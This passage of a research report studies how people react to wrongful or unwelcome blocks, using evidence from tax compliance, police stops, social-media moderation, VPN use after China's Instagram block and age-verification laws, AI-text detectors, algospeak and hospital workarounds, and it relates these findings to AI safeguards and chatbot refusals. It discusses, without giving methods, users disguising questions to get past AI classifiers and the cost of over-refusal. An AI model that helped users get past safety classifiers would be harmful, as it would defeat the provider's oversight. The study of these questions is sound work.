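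The link between fairness and behaviour was weak. In the three samples, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) in perceived fairness went with a fall of 0.31 to 0.44 standard deviations in defiance. A rise of one standard deviation in defiance went with a rise of 0.18 to 0.27 in admitted non-compliance. Multiplying these figures links a rise of one standard deviation in perceived fairness to a fall of only about 0.08 in admitted non-compliance. The true link may be stronger, since many tax evaders will not admit to evasion in a questionnaire. If AI users are similar, a provider gains little from being liked and more from not giving users reason to treat it as an opponent.

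Wenzel (2002), in *The Impact of Outcome Orientation and Justice Concerns on Tax Compliance*, analysed answers from 2,040 Australians. The answers seem to come from the first of the same two surveys, so the results are not independent confirmation. Self-interest explained whether people declared their wages and whether they looked for ways to minimise tax. Fairness helped explain how people declared other income and claimed deductions, and it mattered more to those who identified strongly with Australia. Wenzel also describes an earlier survey by Porcano in which people who admitted past evasion rated the tax system's procedures as fairer than others did.

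Gobena, in *Towards Integrating Antecedents of Voluntary Tax Compliance* (2017), reports surveys conducted with Marius van Dijke in Ethiopia and the United States. Perceived fairness alone did not predict voluntary compliance once the analysis included trust, national identification or the tax office's power. Among 231 Ethiopian business owners, fairness predicted compliance only for those who saw the office as harsh or as poor at catching evaders. One version of the analysis also contradicts the Australian result. Among 200 Americans, fairness mattered more to people who identified weakly with their country, while among 217 Ethiopians it mattered more to those who identified strongly.

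The disagreement matters for AI providers because their customers probably identify with them only weakly. The Australian evidence suggests that fair treatment would do little to change such customers' behaviour, but the American evidence suggests it might do a good deal. The surveys also differed in that the Australians reported whether they had evaded tax, while Gobena asked people why they paid, with answers such as "I regard it as my duty as a citizen". A person can hold that view while hiding part of her income.

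### Investors who thought they had followed the rules

The situation of a group of Australian investors was closer to that of a wrongly blocked user. In the 1990s, tens of thousands of people put money into schemes that promoters presented as a legal way to reduce tax. In 1998 the tax office decided the schemes were tax avoidance, cancelled deductions from earlier years, and demanded the unpaid tax with interest and penalties. Many investors felt they had acted in good faith on professional advice, and large numbers refused to pay.

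Kristina Murphy surveyed 2,292 of these investors for *The Role of Trust in Nurturing Compliance* (2004). Those who thought the tax office had treated them unfairly trusted it less, and those who trusted it less were more resistant to it. In *Procedural Justice and Compliance Behaviour* (2008), Murphy and Tyler followed 652 people in a tax dispute. People who had felt unfairly treated later reported less compliance, and their emotional reactions partly explained the link. Because the questions about fairness came first, later behaviour could not have influenced the answers, but an older grudge against the tax office could have caused both the feeling of unfair treatment and the lower compliance.

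The investors also had far more at stake than most AI users. A demand for several years of tax can threaten a family's home, while an AI's refusal usually delays a user by a few minutes. The investors are most comparable to users who lose an account they depend on for work.

### Whether explanations can make up for an unfair burden

Whether good explanations can compensate for wrongful blocks depends on how procedural and distributive fairness combine. The website Austaxpolicy summarizes an experiment on this question, published as *Fairness, Legitimacy, and Tax Compliance*. The researchers asked 389 American taxpayers to imagine being a man with some cash earnings. Participants read that the tax office had treated him fairly or unfairly in two respects: how it resolved disputes (procedural fairness) and how much tax he paid compared with others (distributive fairness). They then predicted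 whether he would report the cash.

Both kinds of fairness made participants more likely to say that the taxpayer would report honestly. The effects were small to medium, almost equal in size, and independent of each other. If each kind of fairness raised the chance of honest reporting by 10 percentage points (an invented figure), a fair procedure would add 10 points whether or not the tax burden was fair, and vice versa. A virologist who got a courteous explanation for every wrongful block would resent the blocks less, but the unequal burden would reduce her compliance by as much as before.

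Gobena reached a different conclusion from surveys in Ethiopia and the United States, where the two kinds of fairness did interact if people saw the tax office as legitimate. They may interact as earlier research on organisations suggests, with people responding well as long as either the procedure or the outcome is fair. In that case a good explanation could largely compensate for an unfair burden. The experiment is better evidence about causes because it randomly assigned the fair and unfair versions to participants. But they were predicting what an imaginary man would do, and people may overestimate how much fairness matters when their own money is at stake.

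### The reminder letters

Wenzel (2006), in *A Letter from the Tax Office*, tested how fair treatment affects real behaviour. The Australian Taxation Office randomly sent one of three reminders to each of 2,052 small business owners who had missed the deadline for a quarterly tax statement.

The standard letter said that the statement was overdue and warned of penalties and interest. The explanatory letter added why the office was writing, why it could not be more specific, and why it imposed penalties. The respectful letter instead assured recipients that the office believed in their honesty. It acknowledged that they might have forgotten or be going through a difficult time, and said that the office was sorry if penalties made things harder. Before the trial, 199 students rated the letters for fairness on a seven-point scale:

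| Letter | Students' fairness rating | Late filers who then complied |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.09 | 45.8% |
| Explanatory | 4.54 | about 51% |
| Respectful | 4.65 | 51.4% |

The figure for the explanatory letter comes from the odds ratio in the paper. In a group of about 680 people, the respectful letter would have persuaded roughly 38 more to comply than the standard one. This difference was statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95% interval from almost zero to about 11 percentage points. The explanatory letter's advantage was not quite significant by itself, but when Wenzel combined the two new letters, their advantage over the standard one was significant.

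The trial does not show how long the effect lasted. The tax office checked its records once, four to five weeks after sending the letters, and the paper does not report whether the same people filed their next statement on time. Some recipients may only have filed a little sooner than they would have anyway. Timing did affect compliance. Half the letters went out a week earlier than the rest, and the extra week raised the odds of complying before the check by 42%, while the respectful letter raised them by 25%.

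The trial counted people as compliant if they told the tax office that their business had closed. The office had sent these people the reminder by mistake, and their reply worked like a successful appeal. Part of the letters' effect could therefore have come from wrongly contacted people replying, which would be useful for an AI provider that wants to hear about its errors. The paper does not report how many such replies there were. The other people had missed a deadline, so the trial mostly concerns correct enforcement.

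It is also unclear why the new letters worked. The students thought both were more informative and more respectful than the standard letter, so the trial could not separate the effects of these two qualities. Wenzel concedes that recipients may have liked the office better, or wanted to return a kindness, without seeing it as more legitimate.

Wenzel reports less favourable results in a working paper, *Principles of procedural fairness in reminder letters*. It covers what seems to be a wider version of the trial, in which nine letters each went to 500 taxpayers. Some of the letters also mentioned a taxpayer's right to fair treatment. Both the explanatory and the respectful style again increased filing among individuals, but one version of the explanatory letter somewhat reduced filing among companies and other organisations. In the abstract, Wenzel calls the overall evidence "weak and inconsistent".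 If the 2,052 people were part of this trial, the published result is the more encouraging part of a mixed set of findings.

Later trials suggest that contacting people matters more than the tone of the letter. Dong and Sinning (2021), in *Trying to Make a Good First Impression*, tested letters to Australians new to the tax system. A friendly welcome and a warning about penalties each raised filing by about 14 to 15 percentage points compared with no letter. J-PAL's *Improving tax compliance through reminder messages for taxpayers* reviews 36 randomised trials and finds that simplified reminders raise compliance in the short term. *What motivates people to pay their taxes?*, by Floyd, Hallsworth and colleagues, reports a large field trial in which messages about monitoring and enforcement had the most influence. Respectful wording may still help, but a provider should not expect it to replace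 detection.

Wenzel also cites a 1990 experiment by the psychologist Jerald Greenberg at a company that had to cut pay temporarily at some of its plants. Employees stole less, and fewer of them quit, where managers explained the cut in detail and with respect. Their situation resembles that of a wrongly blocked user, who also loses something through no fault of her own. But managers gave each kind of explanation at only one plant, so some other difference between the plants could account for the result.

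### People the police stop without cause

Police stops offer evidence about how innocent people respond to repeated enforcement. At the height of New York's "stop and frisk" policy, officers stopped hundreds of thousands of people a year, and nearly nine in ten stops ended without an arrest or a summons. Tyler, Fagan and Geller surveyed 1,261 young men in the city for *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy* (2014). Those who had experienced more stops, or more intrusive ones, considered the police less legitimate. Their judgments of how fairly the officers had behaved accounted for much of this link. Men who considered the police less legitimate also said they had committed more crime and were less willing to help the police.

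In *The Criminogenic and Psychological Effects of Police Stops on Adolescent Black and Latino Boys* (2019), Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues surveyed 645 boys repeatedly, starting when they were in ninth or tenth grade. Boys who reported a police stop also reported more delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later, even compared with boys whose earlier behaviour had been similar. Psychological distress explained part of the link. Delinquency did not predict later stops, which makes it less likely that the police were simply stopping the boys who offended most.

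Of the enforcement studies so far, this one comes closest to showing that unwanted attention from an authority changes behaviour over many months. However, the researchers did not know which stops were justified. Boys who spent more time on the street with older friends could have encountered more police and more temptation, regardless of their past behaviour. The distress of being searched in public at fifteen is also very different from the irritation of a blocked chatbot request. If distress causes the delinquency, the result may not apply to AI safeguards.

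### The dispute over causation

In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued that research on procedural justice as a whole had not shown that fairer treatment by the police *causes* people to obey the law. They accepted that people who thought the police were fair also tended to obey the law, and they valued fair policing for its own sake.

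Distrust of the police and offending can go together without the distrust causing the offending. Growing up in a neighbourhood with a long history of police abuse may make a man distrust every officer he meets and also give him more opportunities to break the law. Offending may also lead to distrust, because a man who often breaks the law has more unpleasant encounters with the police and may find it comforting to think they are unjust. Statistical controls can remove such influences only if researchers have measured them. Nagin and Telep also point out that few studies had changed how officers behave and then checked whether people committed fewer crimes.

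The same problem arises with AI users. A survey might find that users who think a safeguard is unfair circumvent it more, even if the perceived unfairness doesn't cause the circumvention. People who already bypass safeguards may call them unfair to justify doing so, and people who work on sensitive subjects may have more reason both to complain and to look for workarounds.

Tyler replied in the same volume of the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science* with *Procedural Justice and Policing: A Rush to Judgment?* Tyler points out that laboratory experiments and studies of workplaces, courts and schools also link fair treatment to acceptance of authority, and argues that it would be odd if policing were an exception. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that fairness has no effect anywhere. It is less convincing about the size of the effect in a new setting, which an AI provider would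 need to know.

Three randomised trials bear on this dispute, although the first two came before the 2017 exchange. In the Queensland Community Engagement Trial, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned police breath-testing operations to use either the usual brief routine or a script that explained the purpose of the test, invited questions and thanked the driver. Most drivers at such checkpoints are sober, so they resemble legitimate users whom a safeguard checks and then lets through. Drivers who heard the script viewed the police more favourably. But when Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford repeated the idea in Scotland, drivers in the experimental group were less satisfied and less trusting than the others. The researchers later blamed how the force had introduced the trial to its officers. Neither trial tracked whether drivers obeyed the law more afterwards.

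In *Reforming the Police Through Procedural Justice Training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) randomly divided 120 small, high-crime areas in three American cities into two groups. Officers trained in procedural justice patrolled one group, and officers without the training patrolled the other. The trained officers treated people more fairly and made far fewer arrests. Recorded crime in their areas fell by 14% relative to the other areas.

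This is the best evidence that fairer treatment can reduce offending, but it fits Tyler's explanation poorly. Residents of the areas with trained officers reported less police harassment and violence than residents of the other areas, but did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. If crime fell, increased legitimacy may not have been the reason. Officers who make fewer arrests may also record fewer crimes, which would exaggerate the fall. Only 28 officers took part, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have influenced the results.

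### Rule-breakers on Facebook

The rules of online platforms are the closest parallel to AI usage policies. A private company writes them, software enforces most of them, and a blocked user can try again within seconds. Platforms also record what users do next, so researchers do not have to rely on what users admit.

In *Social Media Governance*, Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues (2021) surveyed Facebook users whose posts the company had removed for breaking its rules, then checked records to see whether they broke the rules again. Those who thought the process was fair had fewer later violations. The study links users' views of one decision to their recorded behaviour, which few of the tax surveys could do.

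Nagin and Telep's objection still applies here, because Facebook did not randomly assign users to fair or unfair treatment. A user who breaks a rule by accident may be more likely than a determined troll to accept the removal and to avoid a second one. The users had also broken a rule, at least in Facebook's judgement. People who are sure of their innocence may find the decision harder to accept, however fair the process.

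### Explanations on Reddit

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) examined a sample of 32 million Reddit posts for *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* Reddit's volunteer moderators sometimes tell users why they removed a post. Users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Many explanations taught users the community's customs, so users may have improved because they now knew the rules, much as Norwegian taxpayers seem to have learned from having their deductions rejected.

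Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over explanations from bots. This is encouraging for AI providers, which could not have a person explain every block. It also suggests that the information in an explanation mattered more than the respect it conveyed, since users would presumably feel more respected by a person than by a bot. But moderators may choose to explain mainly to users who seem well-meaning, and those users might have done better even without an explanation.

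In a companion study, *"Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?"*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand the reason for it. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Users' sense of injustice is a poor measure of how many wrongful blocks a system makes, so the low rate of acceptance does not show that four in five removals were mistakes. Even a provider with very few false positives should expect many complaints.

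An explanation is more useful on Reddit than it may be after a wrongful AI block. A user whose post lacked a required label can add the label. A nurse whose permitted question resembles a forbidden one may learn only that her subject is sensitive, which she already knew. (Experiments on refusals by chatbots test this more directly.)

### Automated removal on Facebook

The strongest evidence about automated enforcement comes from *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2023), in which Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West studied 412 million Facebook comments. Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break a rule and acts on those above a threshold. Comments just above and just below the threshold differ little, and which side a comment falls on is close to chance, so the researchers could compare what happened after each. The software did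 not always act strictly according to the score, so they used a fuzzy regression discontinuity design, which estimates the effect of the deletions caused by the threshold. This design avoids much of the problem that Nagin and Telep describe.

In conversations of up to 20 comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, including by other participants. Users whose comments were deleted also broke fewer rules afterwards. This effect outlasted a temporary drop in how much they commented, so they seem to have become more careful rather than just commenting less. Hiding comments had small effects that were not statistically significant.

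In this case, people whose comments were automatically deleted without a hearing broke fewer rules afterward, on average. If impersonal enforcement simply caused a backlash, they would have broken more. The comments near the threshold included many borderline cases, where wrongful deletions should be more common than among comments with very high scores. If people usually responded to automated enforcement with resentment, it should have been visible in these data.

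An average can still hide resentment among users whose comments broke no rule. Suppose 80% of the deletions were correct and led users to break 10% fewer rules, while the other 20% were mistakes and led users to break 20% more. If both groups had previously broken rules equally often, rule-breaking would fall by 4% overall. To separate the groups, people would have to review a sample of the deleted comments and decide which ones had broken a rule.

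The researchers measured rule-breaking by counting later comments that Facebook hid or deleted. A user who learned to write the same insult in coded language would therefore appear to have reformed. Deletions of other people's later comments also fell, which is harder to explain this way because those people had not lost a comment themselves. This suggests that at least some conversations really became more civil.

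Facebook users could also avoid further deletions by being more polite, while still saying most of what they wanted to say. The result is good evidence that automated enforcement does not generally provoke defiance, but much weaker evidence about people who, like the wrongly blocked virologist, cannot avoid being blocked by following the rules.

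## Natural experiments: when blocking spreads evasion tools

Facebook's commenters could avoid further deletions by writing more politely. But politeness doesn't restore access when a government or company blocks a whole website, so many people look for a way around the block. They usually use a *virtual private network* (VPN), software that routes a person's internet traffic through a computer elsewhere, so that a block based on their location no longer applies.

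Several large blocks began on a known date, so researchers can compare VPN use before and after the block, or between places with and without it. These blocks are good evidence on whether evasion spreads among ordinary people. They are weaker evidence on whether an authority's mistakes cause that spread, because most were deliberate bans rather than classifier errors.

### China's block of Instagram

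The Chinese government blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, a few days into large protests in Hong Kong. It had blocked Twitter in 2009, but Instagram had stayed open and was among the 100 most downloaded iPhone apps in China. In a 2018 article, the political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the Instagram block to study how people start using evasion tools.

Nobody publishes a count of Chinese VPN users, so Hobbs and Roberts looked at Instagram posts instead. Anyone who posted from mainland China after the block had to be evading the firewall. Hobbs and Roberts collected 419,279 posts from September and October that users had tagged with a mainland location. The number of people posting on an average day fell from 6,368 before the block to 3,376 after it, which means that about 53% kept posting.

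Some of those people may already have owned a VPN, but the app rankings suggest that many did not. On 28 September, no VPN was among the ten most downloaded free productivity apps for Chinese iPhones. A day later, four were. One of them, VPN Express, rose from 1,229th place among all apps to sixth. Rankings don't measure how many people downloaded an app, and Hobbs and Roberts could only estimate that 8 to 16 million people evaded the firewall to stay on Instagram, a range that depends on assumptions about how often people post and tag their location.

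People also taught one another how to use VPNs. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* describes a forum where, at one point on the day of the block, users were posting several new VPN tutorials a minute.

The new VPN users also turned to platforms other than Instagram. Downloads of the Facebook and Twitter apps peaked on the day of the block, and the rate at which people in China opened Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. Of these new Twitter users, 80% had set their language to Chinese, compared with 39% of earlier users in China, who had already been evading the firewall. Nearly 80% of the accounts that the new users followed first were about entertainment, the arts or sport.

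Few of them mentioned Hong Kong politics on their first day, but by the second day they did so about as often as other users. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked also jumped, including pages about the 1989 crackdown in Tiananmen Square. (The Wikipedia figures cover readers worldwide, so some of the extra views may have come from outside China.)

Hobbs and Roberts give two reasons to doubt that the protests would have drawn people to Twitter without the block. Sign-ups in mainland China rose noticeably only when Instagram was blocked, not in the first days of the protests. There was also no similar jump in Hong Kong, where the protests were taking place but the firewall does not apply.

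### The gateway effect

Hobbs and Roberts call what happened a *gateway effect*. It has four steps:

1. A block interrupts a habit. The people who stayed on Instagram were those whose posts had attracted the most likes and comments.
2. Some users learn a tool that restores the habit. The others give up, and for them the block works as the government intended.
3. The tool also works on everything else behind the firewall, so reaching a site that the government blocked years ago now takes almost no effort.
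4. Users come across material they had never set out to find.

None of these steps requires anger. Interest in Instagram did not grow, and it lost nearly half its Chinese users, so the effect is not explained by the curiosity about hidden material that sometimes makes censorship backfire. The effect therefore shows how circumvention could become common among AI users who feel no resentment and do not object to the usage policy.

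Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly where a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and punishment for evasion is unlikely. They suggest that China may have tried to wean people off Google by slowing it down for years before blocking it completely. A strict new AI safeguard can be as sudden as the Instagram block, but a blocked user can usually try a rival product and can still use the AI for everything else.

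The third step may also be weaker for AI. A VPN gives access to every site the firewall blocks, whereas a disguise that gets a question past one classifier may fail on another subject or on a later version. An AI model without safeguards is more like a VPN, because a user who adopts it to avoid wrongful blocks also avoids the correct ones.

People with access to evasion tools may not use them if they don't want the blocked content. Hobbs and Roberts cite an experiment in which Chen and Yang gave people in China evasion software and found that many had little interest in content beyond the firewall. Need can also spread evasion without a new ban. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) reports that evasion rose when a health crisis made people want foreign news. Once past the firewall, they again read about censored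 subjects unrelated to the crisis.

The evidence on how long the Instagram effect lasted is indirect. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in July 2017, Hobbs and Roberts checked when the Twitter users discussing his death had joined. About three times as many as expected had signed up in the week after the Instagram block. Since sign-ups that week were about six times normal, each newcomer was roughly half as likely as a typical user to join the discussion. So some people who had come for entertainment were still on Twitter nearly three years later, although the government had since made VPNs harder to use. The data cannot show how many had given up, or how many had moved abroad and no longer needed a VPN.

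The Instagram block was deliberate, though unwelcome and very broad. People suspected at the time that its purpose was to stop pictures of the police using tear gas. If so, it also affected millions of users who had posted no such pictures.

### Age checks in American states

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring pornography websites to verify that their visitors are adults. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld the Texas version. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, responded in most of the states by blocking all visitors, including adults. XVideos, a large competitor based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws.

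The laws were meant to stop minors, for whom the block is correct. Adults also lost access to Pornhub, although no law barred them from using it. This report counts the block on adults as wrongful, even though it came from a company's decision rather than a mistake about any individual.

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, examined Google searches in these states. They compared each one with a "synthetic" state, a statistical estimate of how searches would have developed without the law, based on states that had not passed one. Apart from an early look at Louisiana, they registered their hypotheses and method in advance, which limited their freedom to choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same changes over the first three months:

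| Search term | Change compared with the synthetic state |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48% |
| VPN | +24% |

Interest in VPNs was strongest at the start. Google reports searches on a scale where 100 is a term's busiest week. Searches for "VPN" exceeded the estimate by a total of 95 points in the first month and by about 39 points a month in the next two. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, found in a separate analysis that the increase lasted about 20 weeks.

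These figures don't show whether people soon gave up on VPNs. Someone who has installed a VPN has no reason to keep searching for one, so searches would decline even if everyone kept using theirs.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured use more directly, with browsing records from a changing panel of about 550,000 American adults who had agreed to let a company track their devices. The records give each device's registered home area, so a visit to Pornhub from a blocked state can still be traced to that state even if a VPN makes it appear to come from elsewhere.

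Before the restrictions, about 50 of every 100 hours that panel members spent on the 25 leading adult sites went to sites that later ignored the laws. The other 50 hours were on sites that complied, and they divided as follows:

| What happened to the hours on complying sites | Hours |
|---|---|
| Continued on the same sites, apparently through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
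| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Everyone in the panel was an adult, so the laws were not meant to stop them. About 60% of the time they had spent on the restricted sites continued through circumvention, about 20% moved to competing sites, and about 20% stopped. This split was stable over the study's eight weeks. It is the best available measure of how legitimate users respond to a block they can easily get around.

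Brown and colleagues inferred VPN use from the time that people in blocked states still spent on restricted sites. A little of that time could have been spent looking at the notice that the site had closed. The records also omit private browsing, which is probably common on such sites.

Circumvention was three times as common as switching, although switching needed no tool. Perhaps many people already had a VPN. Lang and colleagues cite a survey in which 46% of American adults said they used one. For people who already had a VPN, the laws gave it another use rather than spreading the tool. Brown and colleagues' data do not separate these people from those who installed a VPN because of the laws, so the 30 hours measure the amount of circumvention but not its spread.

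### Age checks in Britain

Britain introduced a national requirement on 25 July 2025. Adults there can still visit the large sites if they prove their age, for instance with a face scan or an identity document. An adult who uses a VPN instead is usually avoiding an unwelcome check, not a wrongful block. (Some adults do fail the check by mistake, and the regulator found that many services had no complete appeals process for them.)

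Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) shows that many people went along with the checks. Between July and December 2025, 32 services carried out more than 69 million of them. At the same time VPN use rose, but how much of the rise lasted depends on who is counting:

| Measure | Before the law | Peak | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users of VPN apps, Ofcom's first source | About 750,000 | 1.5 million | 900,000 in November 2025 |
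| Daily users of VPN apps, Ofcom's later source | 1.2 million | Not published | 2.2 million in its 2026 report |
| Monthly VPN downloads | Not published | Over 2 million in August 2025 | Nearly 800,000 in April 2026 |

The first row comes from the data company Apptopia, as Ofcom confirmed in *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*. Ofcom's statement that use had doubled implies the figure before the law. In Apptopia's data, most of the increase disappeared within four months. Ofcom then switched to Similarweb, whose estimates show a lasting increase of about 80%, and it now describes the higher level of use as sustained. Two reputable suppliers disagree on whether the surge faded, so neither series is strong evidence on its own.

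The news site Cybernews counted the downloads, and the trade publication Compare the Cloud reported the count in *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month*. Downloads are a weak measure of regular use, because a person who tries three apps and keeps none adds three downloads, while one who uses the same app every day for a year adds one.

Ofcom also warns that it cannot tell from its figures why people use a VPN. Many want privacy or security, and these concerns also seem to explain much of the avoidance of the checks. In an Ofcom survey of people who watch online pornography, 96% of those who had ways of bypassing the checks cited at least one concern about personal data as a reason for not completing them. A participant in another Ofcom study said, "There's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website." Users must also identify themselves to get verified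 access to an AI system, so some legitimate users may prefer a workaround for the same reason.

VPNs can put privacy at risk because the provider handles all of a user's traffic. According to *Online Safety Regulation Increases Privacy Risk* (2026), demand for both safe and risky providers rose in Britain, and their market shares hardly changed.

Many adults neither proved their age nor evaded the check. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third, although Ofcom's data do not include people who turned on a VPN before browsing. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child protection charity, 47% of adults said they were watching less pornography than before.

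### Children, for whom the block is correct

For the government-commissioned survey *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), BMG Research questioned 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17, whom the checks are supposed to stop. About 26% had ever used a VPN, and 22% had done so in the previous three months. Among those who had ever used one, 64% did so at least weekly, and 54% had started within the past year.

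More of the children who had used a VPN wanted to keep their activity private (30%) than wanted to reach age-restricted sites, apps or games (22%). Parents had often helped install the VPN or paid for it. As in the Instagram case, skills spread socially. Half of the children who had got around an age check had learned how from friends their age.

Using a VPN may also lead children to harmful content. Among children in the survey who had bypassed an age check, 64% of those who had used a VPN had then seen harmful content, compared with 43% of those who had not. But children who look for such content may be more likely to get a VPN, and the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

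A child may reach a forbidden site with the same VPN that an adult uses to keep his passport private. Such common tools can make misuse harder to identify, which is a general problem in misuse detection.

### Students who fear AI detectors

AI-text detectors are closer to AI safeguards because they are software that labels a piece of work and can be wrong. Many universities use them to look for essays written by a chatbot. They "remain prone to false positives", according to guidance from the University of Kentucky, and they give a statistical estimate that can't be checked against anything. A student accused of cheating on an essay she wrote herself has been wrongfully blocked in the full sense.

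NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI* describes one such case. Carr, a social work student, had written about her cancer diagnosis, and her school decided that an AI had produced the work. She contested this with evidence, but the school still told her to take a class on writing with integrity and sign an apology. Afterwards she ran everything she wrote through a detector and changed each highlighted passage until the software classified it as human-written. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors," she said.

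Carr was not hiding anything, because the work was her own before and after the changes, and it would be harsh to call this circumvention. But after a single accusation and a failed appeal, she routinely wrote for the software instead of her reader. She feared that a second accusation could cost her the financial aid she depended on, whereas most AI refusals carry no such threat.

Other students go further and use "humanizers", programs that rewrite text so that detectors classify it as human-written. An honest student might use one for protection, but companies also sell them for cheating. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026) describes social media advertisements that promise students they won't get caught. Some detectors are now designed to recognise humanized text as well, so an honest student who uses a humanizer could look more suspicious than before.

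The evidence that honest students do this comes from journalism, and no survey seems to have counted them. The nearest figure comes from a YouGov poll, reported in Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), in which three-quarters of British students who use AI said they felt stressed about wrongful flags. A company that sells student support commissioned the poll, which measured worry rather than behaviour. Some of those students may have used AI in ways their university forbids.

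The evidence about who suffers most is similarly thin. In ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, a lawyer says that detectors often flag autistic students because these students have learned to write in a plain, regular style. That is plausible, but lawyers don't meet the many students who are never accused. In a study from the University of the Philippines, some students supported the use of detectors.

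### Coded spelling on TikTok

Some people on TikTok disguise speech that the platform permits. They respell sensitive words, writing "le$bean" for "lesbian", for example, because they believe the moderation software would otherwise remove a video or quietly show it to fewer people. Users call this *algospeak*.

Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators who write this way. The creators considered the restrictions unjust, and before posting a video they mostly tried to predict how the software would interpret it. In a companion paper, Klug, Steen and Yurechko describe the topics as harmless but seemingly unwanted by the platform. If the creators were right, the blocks they feared were wrongful. But TikTok does not publish the statistics needed to settle this, according to a researcher in the University of Illinois' *How do people use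 self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (2024). In that research, people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression.

The creators interviewed disguised permitted speech because they expected the software to block it, a motive that the VPN studies could not show. Their behaviour therefore depended on what they believed about the software rather than directly on its error rate. A provider that halves its wrongful blocks may see little change in circumvention if users don't notice the improvement. The study cannot show how common this is, though, because it had 19 participants, all chosen for their use of algospeak.

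Organisations also use coded spelling to avoid being flagged. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, a manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that TikTok sometimes flagged its reports on drug policy or extremism almost immediately, and that her team now routinely replaces letters with symbols. This is one employee's account, but it shows coded spelling as an editorial practice in a newsroom, where new colleagues presumably learn it on the job.

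Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* studied the habit on a much larger scale, in the Chinese captions of more than 200,000 videos that retell film plots. The videos came from 96 YouTube channels, most run by people who are also prominent on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The workaround had therefore spread to YouTube, where Douyin's rules do not apply and nobody needed it, though the simplest explanation is that creators upload the same video to both platforms and see no point in correcting it. Moderation in China overlaps with state censorship, so some of the blocks these creators feared would have been correct under the rules, however unwelcome.

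### Shared passwords in hospitals

Hospital staff are entitled to see patients' records, but they have to log in first. The rule is sound and the login doesn't wrongly block anyone. Its only drawback is that it takes time, often while a patient is waiting.

*Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* summarises a study by Hedström and colleagues of two small Swedish hospitals. Staff there wrote passwords on notes above their computers and, in one consultation room, on the wall. They also left the patient registration system permanently logged in so that everyone could use it. In this account, they wanted quick access to patient information, as the compliance budget would predict, and were not protesting against the rules.

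Such practices are hard to count by asking people. In interviews for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, most staff at another hospital denied sharing their login details, but five members of the support team acknowledged that it happened. Those who explained it blamed a lack of time or free computers. Observation avoids the problem of denial. For *Locked the Car, Why Not the Computer*, researchers walked around a hospital and found smartcards still in 20% of unattended computers. Surveys that ask AI users whether they circumvent safeguards will probably miss some cases too.

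A 2013 review, *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, lists more than a dozen studies in which hospital nurses and their colleagues cooperated to get around technology that blocked or delayed their work. Once a ward depends on a shared password, a nurse who insists on her own login slows everyone down, so a workaround can persist even among people who would rather follow the rule.

### When a block eases

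None of these studies followed people after a block ended. Instagram stayed blocked in China, and the studies of age checks cover laws that were still in force. The declines in American searches and in one of the two British series happened while the blocks continued. They show that interest can fade as the novelty wears off or once people have found a tool, but not that people give up a tool when they no longer need it.

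The closest evidence suggests the opposite, since the altered captions stayed on YouTube even though the rules that prompted them did not apply there. But leaving an old caption alone takes no effort, while a VPN may cost money and slow the connection, so people have more reason to stop using it.

Researchers could run a better test if a court suspended an age-verification law in a state where they already had browsing records. They could check whether adults went back to visiting the reopened sites directly, and whether those who kept their VPN used it for anything new. An AI provider could run a similar test each time it retrains a classifier to reduce wrongful blocks. It would compare users the old version had often blocked with similar users it had not, and see whether the first group went back to asking openly.

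## Experiments and surveys on AI refusals

A person refused by a chatbot has options that a blocked Instagram user lacked, such as explaining what she wants. Experiments mostly measure how people feel about a refusal, while surveys and chat logs record what they do after one. Nobody seems to have measured both in the same people.

### Refusal frequency and explanations

Explanations may help only while refusals are fairly rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 Americans 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and finance. Prepared answers appeared on the screen as if a chatbot were typing them. Depending on the group, a participant saw no refusals, two or four, and half of the remaining answers were false. Some groups saw only a sentence saying that the chatbot was unable to answer. In others the chatbot added that it had found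 too little relevant information, or that the information conflicted. Participants rated their satisfaction with each refusal from 1 to 5:

| | Two refusals | Four refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| With explanation | 1.91 | 1.41 |

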